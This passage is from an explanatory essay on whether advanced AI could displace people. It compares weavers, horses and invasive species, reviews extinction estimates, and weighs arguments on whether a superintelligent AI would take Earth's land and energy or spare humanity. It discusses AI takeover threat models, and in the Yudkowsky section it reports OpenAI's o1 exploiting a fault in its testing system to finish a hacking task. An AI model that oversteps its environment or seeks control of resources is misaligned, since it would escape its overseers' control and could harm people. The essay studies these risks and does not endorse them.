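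People differ from horses in several ways that could keep them above the line in Sen's test. One is that people can own property, which horses could not. Shareholders in tractor companies could profit from the tractor, and people who own AI systems could likewise live on the profits even if their own work became worthless. *AGI will not make labor worthless* relies partly on this point. It accepts that comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage, but predicts that the owners of AI will spend their gains on things other people make.

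Property did little to help the weavers because they mostly owned looms, which lost their value along with the weavers' skill. Ownership would protect people from AI only if they owned something that AI made more valuable, such as land or shares in AI companies. Someone who lives on wages and owns no such assets would depend on support from others.

Voters can demand such support. Fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote before 1832, and the weavers' petitions for a minimum wage failed. Later in the century more men gained the vote and trade unions won the right to bargain. Acemoglu and Johnson think this helped workers to share in the gains from machinery after about 1850. They give equal weight to new kinds of work, for example on the railways, so the vote may not have been enough by itself. (It may also lose some of its force if governments no longer need people's work or taxes.)

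Changing trades protected far more people than horses. By 1960, the tractor had replaced the labour of about 1.7 million American farm workers and some 23 million animals. Many of the workers found jobs in towns, but there was no new industry for horses. The weavers' experience shows that changing trades can take decades when the new jobs are elsewhere or go to other people. Workers also need a trade that machines have not entered, and AI may eventually leave none that pays enough to live on.

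Finally, people decide for themselves whether to have children. Breeders could reduce the number of horses within a generation by producing fewer foals, which caused the existing horses little suffering. No one controls human births this way, so poverty need not shrink the population quickly. But if people's incomes fell below the cost of food and they received no support, hunger would reduce the population instead, which would be much worse.

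Lowenstein's comparison is a good warning against assuming that new technology will always raise demand for human work. It is weaker as a forecast of human extinction, because people already controlled the land when they stopped growing feed for horses. He assumes that AI systems with goals of their own will gain similar control over what people need, and the history of the horse provides no evidence for that. The weavers are the closer comparison while people keep their property and their votes, though people who lost both would be in a position much more like the horse's.

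### The five questions for weavers and horses

| | Handloom weavers | American horses and mules |
|---|---|---|
| By what route did the harm come? | Cheaper cloth from factories, and too many weavers, pushed their pay below the cost of a decent life | Tractors and lorries made horses worth less than they cost to raise and feed, so breeders produced fewer |
| Did the newcomer need the incumbent? | Factories needed workers, but mostly hired women and children | Farmers with early tractors still needed horses. By the 1940s most did not |
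| Could the incumbent move, or live another way? | Their children often could. Many older weavers could not | Only as riding horses and pets |
| How fast was the change compared with adaptation? | Pay more than halved in 14 years, while the trade took about half a century to disappear | About 40 years, or several generations of horses, but breeding could not make a horse that matched a tractor |
| Who could have stopped it, and at what cost? | Parliament could have paid for relief or set a minimum wage, at a cost to taxpayers and employers | Farmers and the government, by giving up cheaper power and tens of millions of acres of cropland |

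## What the cases share, and how often displacement happens

The incumbents' losses varied widely across the earlier cases. Most weavers lost their livelihoods but survived, whereas the Neanderthals died out. Comparing the answers to the five questions across cases shows which conditions went with the heaviest losses.

| Incumbent and its loss | Route of harm | Did the newcomer need it? | Could it move or change? | Speed of change | Who could have stopped it? |
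|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P. caudatum* in Gause's tubes: all or nearly all | Competition for food | No | No | Two weeks | Gause, cheaply |
| Red squirrels: most of England and Wales | Competition and a virus | No | In large conifer forests | Too fast to evolve | People, cheaply at first |
| Guam's forest birds: 10 of 12 species | Predation | No | Two species could | Four decades | People, by keeping the snake out |
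| Forest animals: habitat, numbers, some species | Clearing and hunting | Rarely | A few, such as deer | Fast clearing, slow extinctions | People, by giving up farmland |
| Neanderthals: everything | Probably competition | No | Briefly, perhaps in Spain | Thousands of years | Probably nobody |
| Native peoples of Mexico and the Caribbean: most of their population | Disease, forced labour, lost fields | Yes, for labour | Some fled, but disease followed | Too fast to recover | The Spanish Crown, in part |
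| Plains nations: the bison and most of their land | Hunting of bison, confinement | No | Hardly | About a decade | The US government |
| Handloom weavers: their trade | Falling pay | Barely | Their children could | Pay halved in 14 years | Parliament |
| American horses and mules: nearly nine tenths of their number | Falling value of their work | Until about 1940 | As riding animals and pets | About 40 years | Farmers and the government |

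Losses were generally worst where the newcomer did not need the incumbent, the incumbent had no refuge, change came too fast for it to adapt, and several kinds of harm combined. Each of these patterns has exceptions.

### Testing the patterns

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt reached similar conclusions from a survey of extinctions. He attributes most of them to natural disasters or to another species that the victim has had no chance to adapt to and that does not rely on the victim. A predator or disease that relies on its victims usually declines with them. But Guam's snakes could live on lizards instead, and squirrelpox could circulate among grey squirrels.

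Spanish America is the main exception. Colonists needed Native labour, yet the Native population collapsed. Being needed protects an incumbent only while the newcomer has no substitute, and colonists could often replace workers who died. A lack of need removes this protection but does not cause harm by itself. Plants introduced to New Zealand did not need the native ones, yet hardly any native plants died out.

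Refuges explain some of the clearest contrasts. *P. bursaria* survived beside the same rival that displaced *P. caudatum*, and Guam's swiftlet survived in a cave. But a large territory is not a refuge if the newcomer can live there too. When people reached the Americas and Australia, the large animals had whole continents to retreat into, yet 62 to 80 percent of them died out, according to *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), a survey of precedents for AI risk.

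In Africa and Eurasia the losses were only 11 to 26 percent. Animals there had lived beside people and their ancestors for hundreds of thousands of years, long enough to evolve defences. This is good evidence that the speed of change matters, although climate complicates it. A review that Steinhardt follows attributes most of the Eurasian extinctions to climate change and suggests that it worsened the North American ones. Algeo and Shen (2023) argue in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* that climate cannot explain the American losses, because earlier ice ages ended without similar losses.

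The Neanderthals don't fit this pattern well, because they had thousands of years to adapt. Time also helps only if some useful adaptation is possible, and none was possible for workhorses.

Extinctions often have more than one cause. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* reports no conclusive case of introduced plants alone driving a native plant extinct, though they contributed to five extinctions. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* links invasive species to the loss of 82 bird species and 70 subspecies since 1500. Predation played a part in 117 of these 152 losses, habitat damage in 31, disease in 29 and competition in only 6. These figures add up to 183, so some birds must have been harmed in more than one way. On Guam, however, a single predator was enough to cause extinctions.

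Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions that often occur together. On a small island, for example, animals usually have neither a refuge nor any experience of predators.

Incumbents could rarely stop the displacement themselves. The people who could stop it were usually on the newcomer's side or had introduced the newcomer, and they mostly acted late or not at all. With AI, people are both the incumbents and the ones introducing the newcomer.

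### Was intelligence the newcomer's advantage?

Carlsmith describes a view in which intelligent agency is "an extremely powerful force", and the second-species argument rests on the idea that intelligence gave people their dominance. Most of the newcomers in the table had some other advantage. Guam lost its native crow to the snake, although crows are among the most intelligent birds. Neither the squirrelpox virus nor the tractors of the 1920s had any intelligence. The Spaniards had immunity, steel and horses, but there is no good evidence that they were more intelligent than the Aztecs.

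Plants on land may have caused a mass extinction in the sea. Around 380 million years ago, in the Late Devonian, a large share of marine species died out. Algeo and Shen attribute this to plants spreading across the land. In their account, roots broke up rock and released nutrients, which rivers carried to the sea. Algae multiplied on the nutrients, and the water lost its oxygen. Dead algae also carried carbon to the seabed, which lowered carbon dioxide in the air and cooled the climate.

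The explanation fits the chemical traces of cooling and buried carbon, but nobody has clearly shown that an important new group of plants appeared just before the extinction. *Causes of global extinctions in the history of life* lists rival theories, including warming from a massive release of methane. Algeo and Shen also suspect that the first bacteria to produce oxygen, more than two billion years ago, caused an extinction. Oxygen was poisonous to most microbes then alive, but there is little direct evidence that they died out.

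Intelligence seems to help some newcomers settle. In *Smart Moves*, Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011) compared amphibians and reptiles that people had moved to new places. In six of the seven regions examined, the species that established themselves had larger brains for their body size than those that failed. Earlier researchers had found the same for birds and mammals.

Other results give this idea less support. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no such effect among parrots in the United States, where the species that arrived earliest were the most likely to be breeding. According to *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands*, large-brained families were no more likely than others to reach oceanic islands naturally. Brain size is also a crude measure of intelligence, and a species can settle somewhere without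 displacing anything.

Steinhardt looked for evidence on whether more intelligent species often drive less intelligent ones extinct, but could not settle the question. The closest study he found compared mammals exposed to human expansion around the world. The more intelligent ones were less likely to die out, so intelligence may also help existing species survive the arrival of a new one.

People are the best example of a newcomer with superior intelligence. Steinhardt attributes their effect on large animals to a varied diet, teamwork and tools, and intelligence contributes to all three. But this is a single case, and chimpanzees never came to dominate the less intelligent mice. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that the more intelligent species dominates. Intelligence may bring great power beyond a threshold that only people have crossed, but the evidence can't show that such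 a threshold exists.

Snakes and viruses displaced others despite having little or no intelligence, so AI systems might be able to displace people before surpassing them in intelligence. It might be enough for the systems to become numerous and use up something that people need.

### How often a capable newcomer wipes out other species

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one they want to predict, and count how often the outcome occurred. Freitas-Groff did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, with a particular focus on superhuman AGI. One of his classes was the arrival of a species much more capable than those already there. His estimates of the share of species lost in such cases range from 0 to 67 percent.

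| Past events that count as similar | Share of species lost, or chance of human extinction |
|---|---|
| People's arrival, counting genera (groups of related species) of large animals | 67% |
| People's arrival, counting species of large animals | 50% |
| The arrival of an average great ape species | 6.3% |
| The arrival of an average primate species | 0.11% |
| The introduction of one predatory mammal to an island with native birds | 0.58% |
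| The introduction of one plant-eating mammal to such an island | 0% |
| Inventions that might have threatened humanity | 0.6 to 6.3% in 50 years |
| Known threats such as asteroids and engineered diseases | About 0.005% in 50 years, on average |

Freitas-Groff counted eight species of great ape, including people, and knew of no extinctions that the other seven had caused. He therefore divided the 50 percent for people by eight to get the figure for great apes. For primates, he divided it by 450.

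For the first fifty years after a capable newcomer arises, his estimates have an arithmetic mean of 6.7 percent and a geometric mean of 0.5 percent. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. To find the geometric mean of three numbers, one multiplies them together and takes the cube root. Taking only the species figures for people, the average ape and the average primate, the two means are:

(50 + 6.25 + 0.11) / 3 = 19 percent

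∛(50 × 6.25 × 0.11) = 3.3 percent

(Freitas-Groff's version of the geometric mean uses odds instead of percentages, which would give about 4 percent here. He also replaces zeros with the next smallest estimate, because a single zero would reduce the whole mean to zero.)

The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean matters a great deal when the estimates differ by a factor of several hundred. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest estimates. In the geometric mean, a tenfold difference between small estimates matters as much as one between large estimates, so the low figure for primates lowers it a lot.

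Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 50 percent or 0.1 percent. A species' chance of dying out is then the arithmetic mean of 25 percent, rather than the geometric mean of 2.2 percent. The arithmetic mean is therefore the better guide for someone who thinks any of the estimates could be the true rate. A reader who considers humans an outlier should give the human figure less weight, whichever mean they use.

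Freitas-Groff points out that the exceptional case, humans, is also the most intelligent species, so AI might resemble humans more than it resembles the average ape. He also says that, as far as he can tell, no other new species has caused a mass extinction. Algeo and Shen's account of land plants contradicts this, but including plants would hardly change the average, because countless other species arose without causing a mass extinction.

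### Why control came out likelier than extinction

Averaging across all his classes, Freitas-Groff estimates that AI would control 16 to 26 percent of the resources now available to people, but would have only a 0.03 to 4 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2070. The comparison with other species did not produce this gap. In that class, the newcomer captured an average of 6 percent of resources by the arithmetic mean and 0.014 percent by the geometric mean, both lower than the corresponding figures for extinction.

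The gap comes from his other classes. Governments and companies control a large share of the world's wealth, AI could automate a large part of the economy, and several inventions have transformed society. None of these has wiped out humanity. The result is plausible and agrees with the historical cases, in which incumbents lost territory or livelihoods more often than they died out. But it depends partly on how the classes are defined. A machine that could do the work would not necessarily control the wealth, because its owner may keep the profits and the power to switch it off.

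His treatment of inventions shows how much depends on what one counts. If humanity has survived n threatening inventions, he estimates the chance that the next one causes extinction as

1 / (2 + 2n)

The formula gives 50 percent when there are no past inventions to go on, and each invention that people survive lowers the estimate. Counting the history as nine broad kinds of threatening invention gives 5 percent, while counting the same history as eighty separate inventions gives 0.6 percent. The formula can never give zero, so part of the answer comes from the starting assumption.

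Steinhardt used a different class of events, those that killed a large share of the world's population within ten years. Eleven events since 1500 have killed at least 1 percent, about one every fifty years. He estimates a 5 percent chance that an event in the next 25 years will kill 10 percent, based on how much rarer these events become as they get deadlier. All 11 past events were epidemics, wars or famines, and no new technology was the direct cause. He still adds 10 percentage points for AI, because AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly and coordinate, as past causes of catastrophe could. That addition is his own judgement and does not come from the historical rate.

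### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Most unequal species live together without disaster. Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay first posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is the right precedent for AI whose goals differ from people's. He describes three peaceful outcomes:

- Mutualism is a relationship that leaves both sides better off. People could wipe out bees, but they protect them because bees pollinate crops.
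- Avoidance is cheaper than conflict. Jellyfish sting people, who usually swim somewhere else instead of trying to exterminate them.
- Indifference is the most common outcome. People pay no attention to most plankton, and most plankton are none the worse for it.

He doesn't expect greater ability to change these proportions much, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as destruction. An AI system that needed electricity might seize the existing supply, or it might invent a better way to generate its own.

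Brennan-Marquez guesses that the goals of a powerful, misaligned AI would match people's in 5 percent of cases, conflict with them in 25 percent and be unrelated in 70 percent. He puts the chance of catastrophe at zero if the goals match, 25 percent if they conflict and 2 to 3 percent if they are unrelated. Together, these estimates imply an overall chance of catastrophe of about 8 percent, though he arrives at 9.

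He bases these proportions on the whole living world, including the many species of the deep sea, where people have hardly any use for the space. But he acknowledges that conflict arises mainly between species competing for resources in the same environment, so the relevant comparison is with animals that need the same land or food as people. If conflict accounted for 80 percent of cases and unrelated goals for 15 percent, his own estimates of the chance of catastrophe would give a total of about 20 percent.

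The record of extinctions partly supports both sides. *Marine conservation palaeobiology* reports that of about 150,000 species assessed for the IUCN's Red List, 1,245 have died out, at least in the wild. That is less than 1 percent, so most species have survived people. Only 20 of the extinct species lived in the sea or in brackish water. Biologists know less about marine life and may have missed some losses, but we would expect this difference if living near people makes a species vulnerable.

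Survival is also a low standard for peaceful coexistence. Most whale species survived whaling, so a count of extinctions would leave out the harm it did to them.

### How famous disasters bias the estimate

Every case in the table at the start of this comparison ended in displacement, and people study these cases largely for that reason. We can learn from them how displacement happens, but not how often. Suppose 1,000 species arrive in new places and 10 of them devastate the native species. If historians write about all 10 disasters and only 10 of the harmless arrivals, half of the cases in their books will be disasters, although the true rate is 1 percent.

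IPBES's *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts* reports that more than 37,000 alien species have established themselves around the world, and that more than 3,500 of them have documented harmful effects. The same assessment found that 218 invasive species have caused 1,215 local extinctions, according to CETAF, a network of European natural history institutions. So about one established species in ten is known to do harm, and about one in 170 is known to have wiped out a native population somewhere. Both rates would be lower if they counted arrivals that failed to establish themselves, and higher if they included harm that nobody has noticed or that has yet to happen.

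A list of harmless newcomers can be just as selective, since an optimist can choose bees and plankton where a pessimist would choose Guam's birds. Freitas-Groff discusses the complaint that such debates become "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class that suits it. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which assumptions a high or low estimate requires.

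A better reference class for unintended displacement would include every newcomer that used a resource the incumbent needed, could manage without the incumbent, and could reach everywhere the incumbent lived, whether or not any harm followed. None of these surveys counts cases this way. The existing figures make it hard to argue from historical frequencies alone either that extinction is nearly certain or that the risk is negligible. Going further requires asking how far AI systems would need the same things as people.

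## Would AI take the land, energy and materials that people need?

AI systems can compete with people only for things that both need. The data centres that run them already use electricity, water and land, but the amounts are still small, and people decide how much to allow. AI could displace people this way only if that use grew enormously and whoever controlled it had no reason to leave people enough.

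### What data centres use now

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption by data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50 percent. Data centres as a whole used about 1.7 percent of the world's electricity, based on the global total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The IEA expects them to use around 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3 percent. Local effects can be much larger. The biggest data centre under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households, according to the IEA.

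Data centres also use water for cooling. A 2024 report by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres consumed 66 billion litres directly in 2023, less than half of what the country's public water systems draw in a day. Generating the data centres' electricity consumed about 12 times as much water as they consumed directly.

Data centre buildings take up little land, but solar farms to power them would need more. The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. If a solar farm yields 10 watts per square metre of ground, supplying that power would take about 5,500 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of the English county of Norfolk.

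Whether data centres raise household bills depends on where they are. A new customer can lower bills where power stations have spare capacity, because more people share the fixed costs, but can raise them where utilities must build more. A 2025 study by the Berkeley laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall between 2019 and 2024 in the American states where electricity use grew fastest. But supply has since become tight in PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern states. Reserving power stations there for 2025–26 cost $14.7 billion, which customers pay through their bills, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that to data centres.

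People and companies currently make all of these decisions. Squirrels spread without anyone's approval, but a data centre needs an investor, a building permit and usually a grid connection. Governments can decide who pays for new power lines, and some communities have opposed new sites.

### How people could be outbid

People could lose land or energy without anyone attacking them, because someone else could pay more. Suppose a hectare of wheat earns $1,500 a year. Under solar panels, the same hectare could generate about 880 megawatt-hours a year. If AI makes each megawatt-hour worth $10 more than it costs to produce, the panels earn $8,800, almost six times as much as the wheat. The owner will then choose panels unless the price of wheat rises far higher, and poor families may not be able to afford wheat at that price.

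The chemist Ugo Bardi warns in *The Limits to AIs* that people could be "paneled out" in this way. At present, though, a small area of solar panels would meet all the electricity demand from data centres, and covering more farmland would make electricity too cheap to be worth producing. Farmland would be at risk only if AI's demand for electricity kept growing.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues that people could keep their jobs even if AI becomes better than them at everything, because the supply of computing will always be limited. Suppose a certain amount of computing can produce either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. Using it for the appointment would mean losing $2,000 of engineering, so a human doctor keeps her job even though her appointment is worth only $200. This argument relies on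 comparative advantage, which did not protect horses from being replaced.

It would not save the doctor either if firms could easily add more computing. If they could supply another AI appointment for $50, she could charge at most $10, because hers is worth a fifth as much.

Smith recognises this danger. He writes that if firms could make more computing just by using more energy, they might profit from bidding up the price of energy until people could not afford food. He gives two milder precedents. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In late nineteenth-century India, farmers grew crops for sale elsewhere, which probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

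Smith doubts that energy will become the only limit, because chip factories are hard to build. Their cost has doubled about every four years. The IEA expects the current shortage of fast memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. But these are limits on how fast firms can build, and they may ease as firms build more factories. When Smith republished his essay in 2026, he added that the real economic danger is that AI will take too much land and energy, and he called for laws to limit data centres.

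### Wages when machines can do every job

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens to wages as machines take over more tasks. Producing anything requires many tasks, some of which only people can do at first. With one of the settings they use, output and wages are

Y = 1 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)

w = Y² × (1 − Φ)²

- Y is output per worker, and w is the wage.
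- Φ (phi) is the share of tasks that machines can do.
- K is the amount of machinery per worker. One unit can do as much work as one person.

If there are ten units of machinery per worker, the results are:

| Tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

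Wages rise at first because machines do their tasks so cheaply that the remaining human tasks become more valuable. Wages later fall because too many workers compete for the few tasks left. Above 91 percent, the equations no longer apply because people also work alongside machines on automated tasks. A worker then earns only as much as a machine that does the same work, since no employer needs to pay more.

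In the full model, firms can also build more machines. If some tasks always remain for people and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. But this changes when production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. In one simulation, a tenth of all income goes to the owners of such a resource. Wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines, although machines still cannot do every task. The limited resource makes building more machines less worthwhile, so automation outpaces the growth in the number of machines.

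Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, agrees that wages will come to equal the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker. But he argues that total wages cannot fall below their level in an economy without such AI. If they did, some workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and earn their old wages. The table is consistent with his argument, because the wage ends where it began, at 1.0, although this is almost 80 percent below its peak.

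Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if other resources are scarce. People in the zone would need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy to get them. He thinks the losses would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both. He also shows that wages and rents together would not fall, so landowners would gain at least as much as workers lost.

Both forecasts hold only if machines can do all the essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if one essential physical task remained that machines could not do, workers could keep a fixed share of income no matter how much computing grew.

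### Who owns the land and the machines

In Restrepo's model, the share of income that goes to wages is at most

H / (Q + H)

- H is the amount of computing needed to replace all human workers.
- Q is the amount of computing that exists.

If Q is 99 times H, workers receive at most 1 percent of all income, and nearly everything else goes to the owners of computing.

Someone who lived on wages could not keep up with rents in such an economy. If wages stayed the same and rents rose by 10 percent a year, a worker could afford to rent only 39 percent as much land after 10 years as at the start, and 15 percent after 20 years.

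Redistribution could solve this problem cheaply. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) proposes giving workers a small share of rapidly growing output. If wages were 1 percent of income, a 2 percent tax on the rest would almost triple what workers received. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing the returns. Smith thinks most governments would step in before people starved.

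These remedies rely on governments that are willing and able to enforce them. The United States, for example, did not enforce the Plains nations' treaty rights to the bison. Smith also worries that AI systems might own themselves, in which case their profits would no longer go to people.

### Waste heat as a by-product

An AI economy could also harm people without taking anything from them. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and enough heat would warm the planet even if none of the energy came from fossil fuels. This would lower the number of people that Earth could support, much as clearing a forest lowers the number of monkeys that can live there.

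People use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The IEA's figures imply that homes, vehicles and factories use about 1.4 × 10¹³ watts, and power stations lose most of the rest as heat.

Sunlight reaches Earth at 1,360 watts per square metre. Earth intercepts a disc of it with a radius of about 6.4 million metres, or 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. It reflects about 30 percent and absorbs the remaining 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts.

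One percent of the absorbed sunlight is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 60 times what people use now. Spread over Earth's surface, this is about 2.4 watts per square metre, roughly the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air. If energy use grows at a yearly rate g, the number of years it takes to reach this level is

t = ln(60) / ln(1 + g)

At 3 percent growth, this takes about 140 years. At 30 percent it takes 16 years, and nine more years would bring the total to 10 percent of the absorbed sunlight, enough to make much of Earth uninhabitable. People would have more than a century to respond to the slower growth, but the faster growth could happen before countries agreed on a single international treaty.

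Nobody has seen the world's energy use grow by 30 percent a year. The IEA estimates that economic growth due to AI might raise world energy demand in 2035 by only 1 to 4 percent. Growth of 30 percent a year would probably require robots that could build more robots, power stations and factories with little human help.

The amount of heat added to the planet also depends on the energy source. Fossil fuels, nuclear power and fusion release energy as heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in the fuel. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway, but they take up land. An AI economy that used solar power to avoid overheating the planet might therefore need more of the land that people farm.

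### Open-ended and satiable goals

How much an AI system would take depends partly on whether its goals are open-ended or satiable. More resources always help with an open-ended goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible, while a satiable goal, such as proving one particular theorem, can be fully met.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects powerful systems to have open-ended goals. He argues that companies want AI that can solve very hard problems, and that training a system to solve them also trains it not to give up. If a company built an AI that was content with a single solar panel, he argues, the company would consider that AI a failure and build another AI.

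His example is a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The model had to retrieve a piece of text from another program, but that program had failed to start. The model found a fault in the testing system, used it to start a new copy of the program and made the copy reveal the text.

This is good evidence of persistence but weak evidence of an open-ended goal. The model needed one piece of text, and nothing in the test suggests that it would have sought more after getting it.

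Yudkowsky also makes arguments that do not depend on this example. If training gives a system many goals, only one has to be open-ended for the system to seek more energy. A system inclined to do little work itself might still build a more ambitious one to do that work. Even a goal that can be fully met can lead a system to acquire more resources if they make success more certain. Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence* with a machine whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips. After making them, it keeps acquiring resources to check its count.

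Developers might deliberately give AI systems goals that take few resources to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends satisfying such preferences where possible, so that systems have less reason to misbehave. But it warns that this would not be enough once AI became vastly more powerful than people, because these more powerful systems might still take control.

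### What it would cost to spare people

Yudkowsky disputes the view that a superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that share of the energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares the AI to the businessman Bernard Arnault, who does not give people $77 just because they ask, although that is the same share of his $170 billion fortune.

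Yudkowsky accepts that keeping people alive would take few resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, though growing their food takes far more. But he argues that a superintelligence that didn't want to keep people alive wouldn't do so just because it would be easy. He also rejects the claim that people could trade for the sunlight, because a superintelligence could probably make better use of it than they could.

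His colleague Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would have another reason to kill people, because people who had built one superintelligence might build a second that could become its rival.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that an AI would gain only about a billionth to a trillionth of its resources by killing people, so even a very slight preference for keeping them alive would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that protecting animals they will never see. Christiano thinks training could easily leave an AI with a little concern for the people who made it.

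Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, which hardly matters to a project lasting billions of years. He suggests that an AI might spare people because it cared about them, or because someone else would reward it, such as an alien civilisation it expected to meet. The second reason is much more speculative, since nobody knows whether such aliens exist or what they would want.

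Greenblatt also describes how an AI that cared slightly about people could still fail to save them. An impatient AI might see a month's delay as a serious loss. Several AI systems might be racing one another, so any that slowed down would lose resources to the rest. Or an AI might never get round to saving people because it cared so little about them. Even an AI that did save people might keep them in a shelter while it destroyed the rest of the living world.

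Greenblatt guesses that an AI that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to spare people in 85 percent of cases, and that the motive would fail in about 20 percent of those. This gives a probability of about 70 percent that such a motive exists and is enough to spare people. One reader put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10 to 15 percent, which would lower that probability to at most 12 percent with Greenblatt's failure rate. The two largely agree about how few resources it would take to keep people alive, but disagree about whether an AI would care about people at all.

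If AI took over, Christiano gives about even odds of billions of deaths, and Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent. Both think an AI could kill people to win a conflict, as well as to take their resources. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that many people would die passively as factories spread, because they would fight back.

Another reason for hope, from Matthew Barnett, is that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them, especially if its goals can be fully satisfied. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) agrees that people would lose nothing if an AI could get everything it wanted without using what they have. But an AI with an open-ended goal could always use more, and could outbid people for land and energy without going to war. Yudkowsky's argument fits such an AI better than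 Barnett's, which works best for systems that want little.

### Energy and materials in space

Bardi thinks AI systems will eventually leave most of Earth to people. A solar panel in space receives 1,360 watts per square metre all the time, while a panel in the best places on Earth averages about 200. Even on Earth, panels work best in deserts, where few people live. He estimates that 30 to 40 percent of ice-free land is poor for solar power but suitable for people. AI systems and people might then occupy different places, as trees grow in a valley and grass grows above the treeline.

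His future would be uncomfortable for people, because AI systems would mine much of what remains in the ground and people might have to live by farming and by recycling the ruins of their cities. It also depends on AI systems finding that Earth's resources are not worth taking. Yudkowsky would answer that a system with an open-ended goal could use the energy on Earth as well as the energy in space.

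Sparing people would be a small sacrifice for an AI only after it could reach resources in space. Farms cover more than a third of Earth's land, so an AI economy confined to Earth would have to give up a great deal to leave them alone. Christiano and Greenblatt arrive at tiny fractions because they compare the sacrifice with everything an AI might eventually control, most of it far from Earth. People would be in the most danger before AI could reach those resources, if several AI systems were competing for land and energy on Earth and none could risk falling behind.

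## Would AI go on needing people?

AI systems in 2026 could not mine copper, repair power stations or build chips without people. Some writers think this reliance makes AI much less dangerous than a rival species. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema magazine, 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that AI and people were far more likely to develop a mutualism, a relationship that benefits both, than to compete.

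### The case for mutualism

Richards and colleagues listed three ways in which one species has driven another extinct, and argued that none of them applied to AI:

- *Competition for resources.* People supply AI with its energy, raw materials, chips and networks, so it does not have to take them from anyone.
- *Hunting and over-consumption.* AI cannot physically hunt people. It could kill many of them if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build such weapons and hand over control.
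- *Changes to the climate or the victim's niche.* Emissions from AI were tiny compared with those from construction and transport, and people decide how many data centres to build.

They concluded that a superintelligent AI would try to preserve people because it would recognise that it depended on them as much as they depend on oxygen-producing plants. They accepted that this could change if machines took over the whole supply chain, from the mines to the data centres. But they thought full automation was a long way off, and that each major step towards it would give people a chance to intervene.

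The machines AI runs on would stop working without people. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will wipe people out soon, but a weaker reason to expect mutualism. People need oxygen from plants, yet they have cleared a large part of the world's forests, because they do not need any particular forest. AI might similarly need several million technicians without needing the other eight billion people.

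The people who supply AI with resources may also be different from the people who lose by it. A landowner who sells a field for a data centre gains from the sale, while a neighbour may gain nothing and pay more for electricity. The essay is about extinction, so it does not rule out smaller losses like those of the handloom weavers.

### What robots could do by late 2026

Richards and colleagues expected robots to improve much more slowly than software, because software can be copied almost instantly and can improve itself through automated trials. That expectation looked less secure by November 2026, when Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Google said the model helps robots handle everyday tools and delicate, flexible objects (Daws, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for factory humanoids*).

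Google tested the model on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the success rates:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

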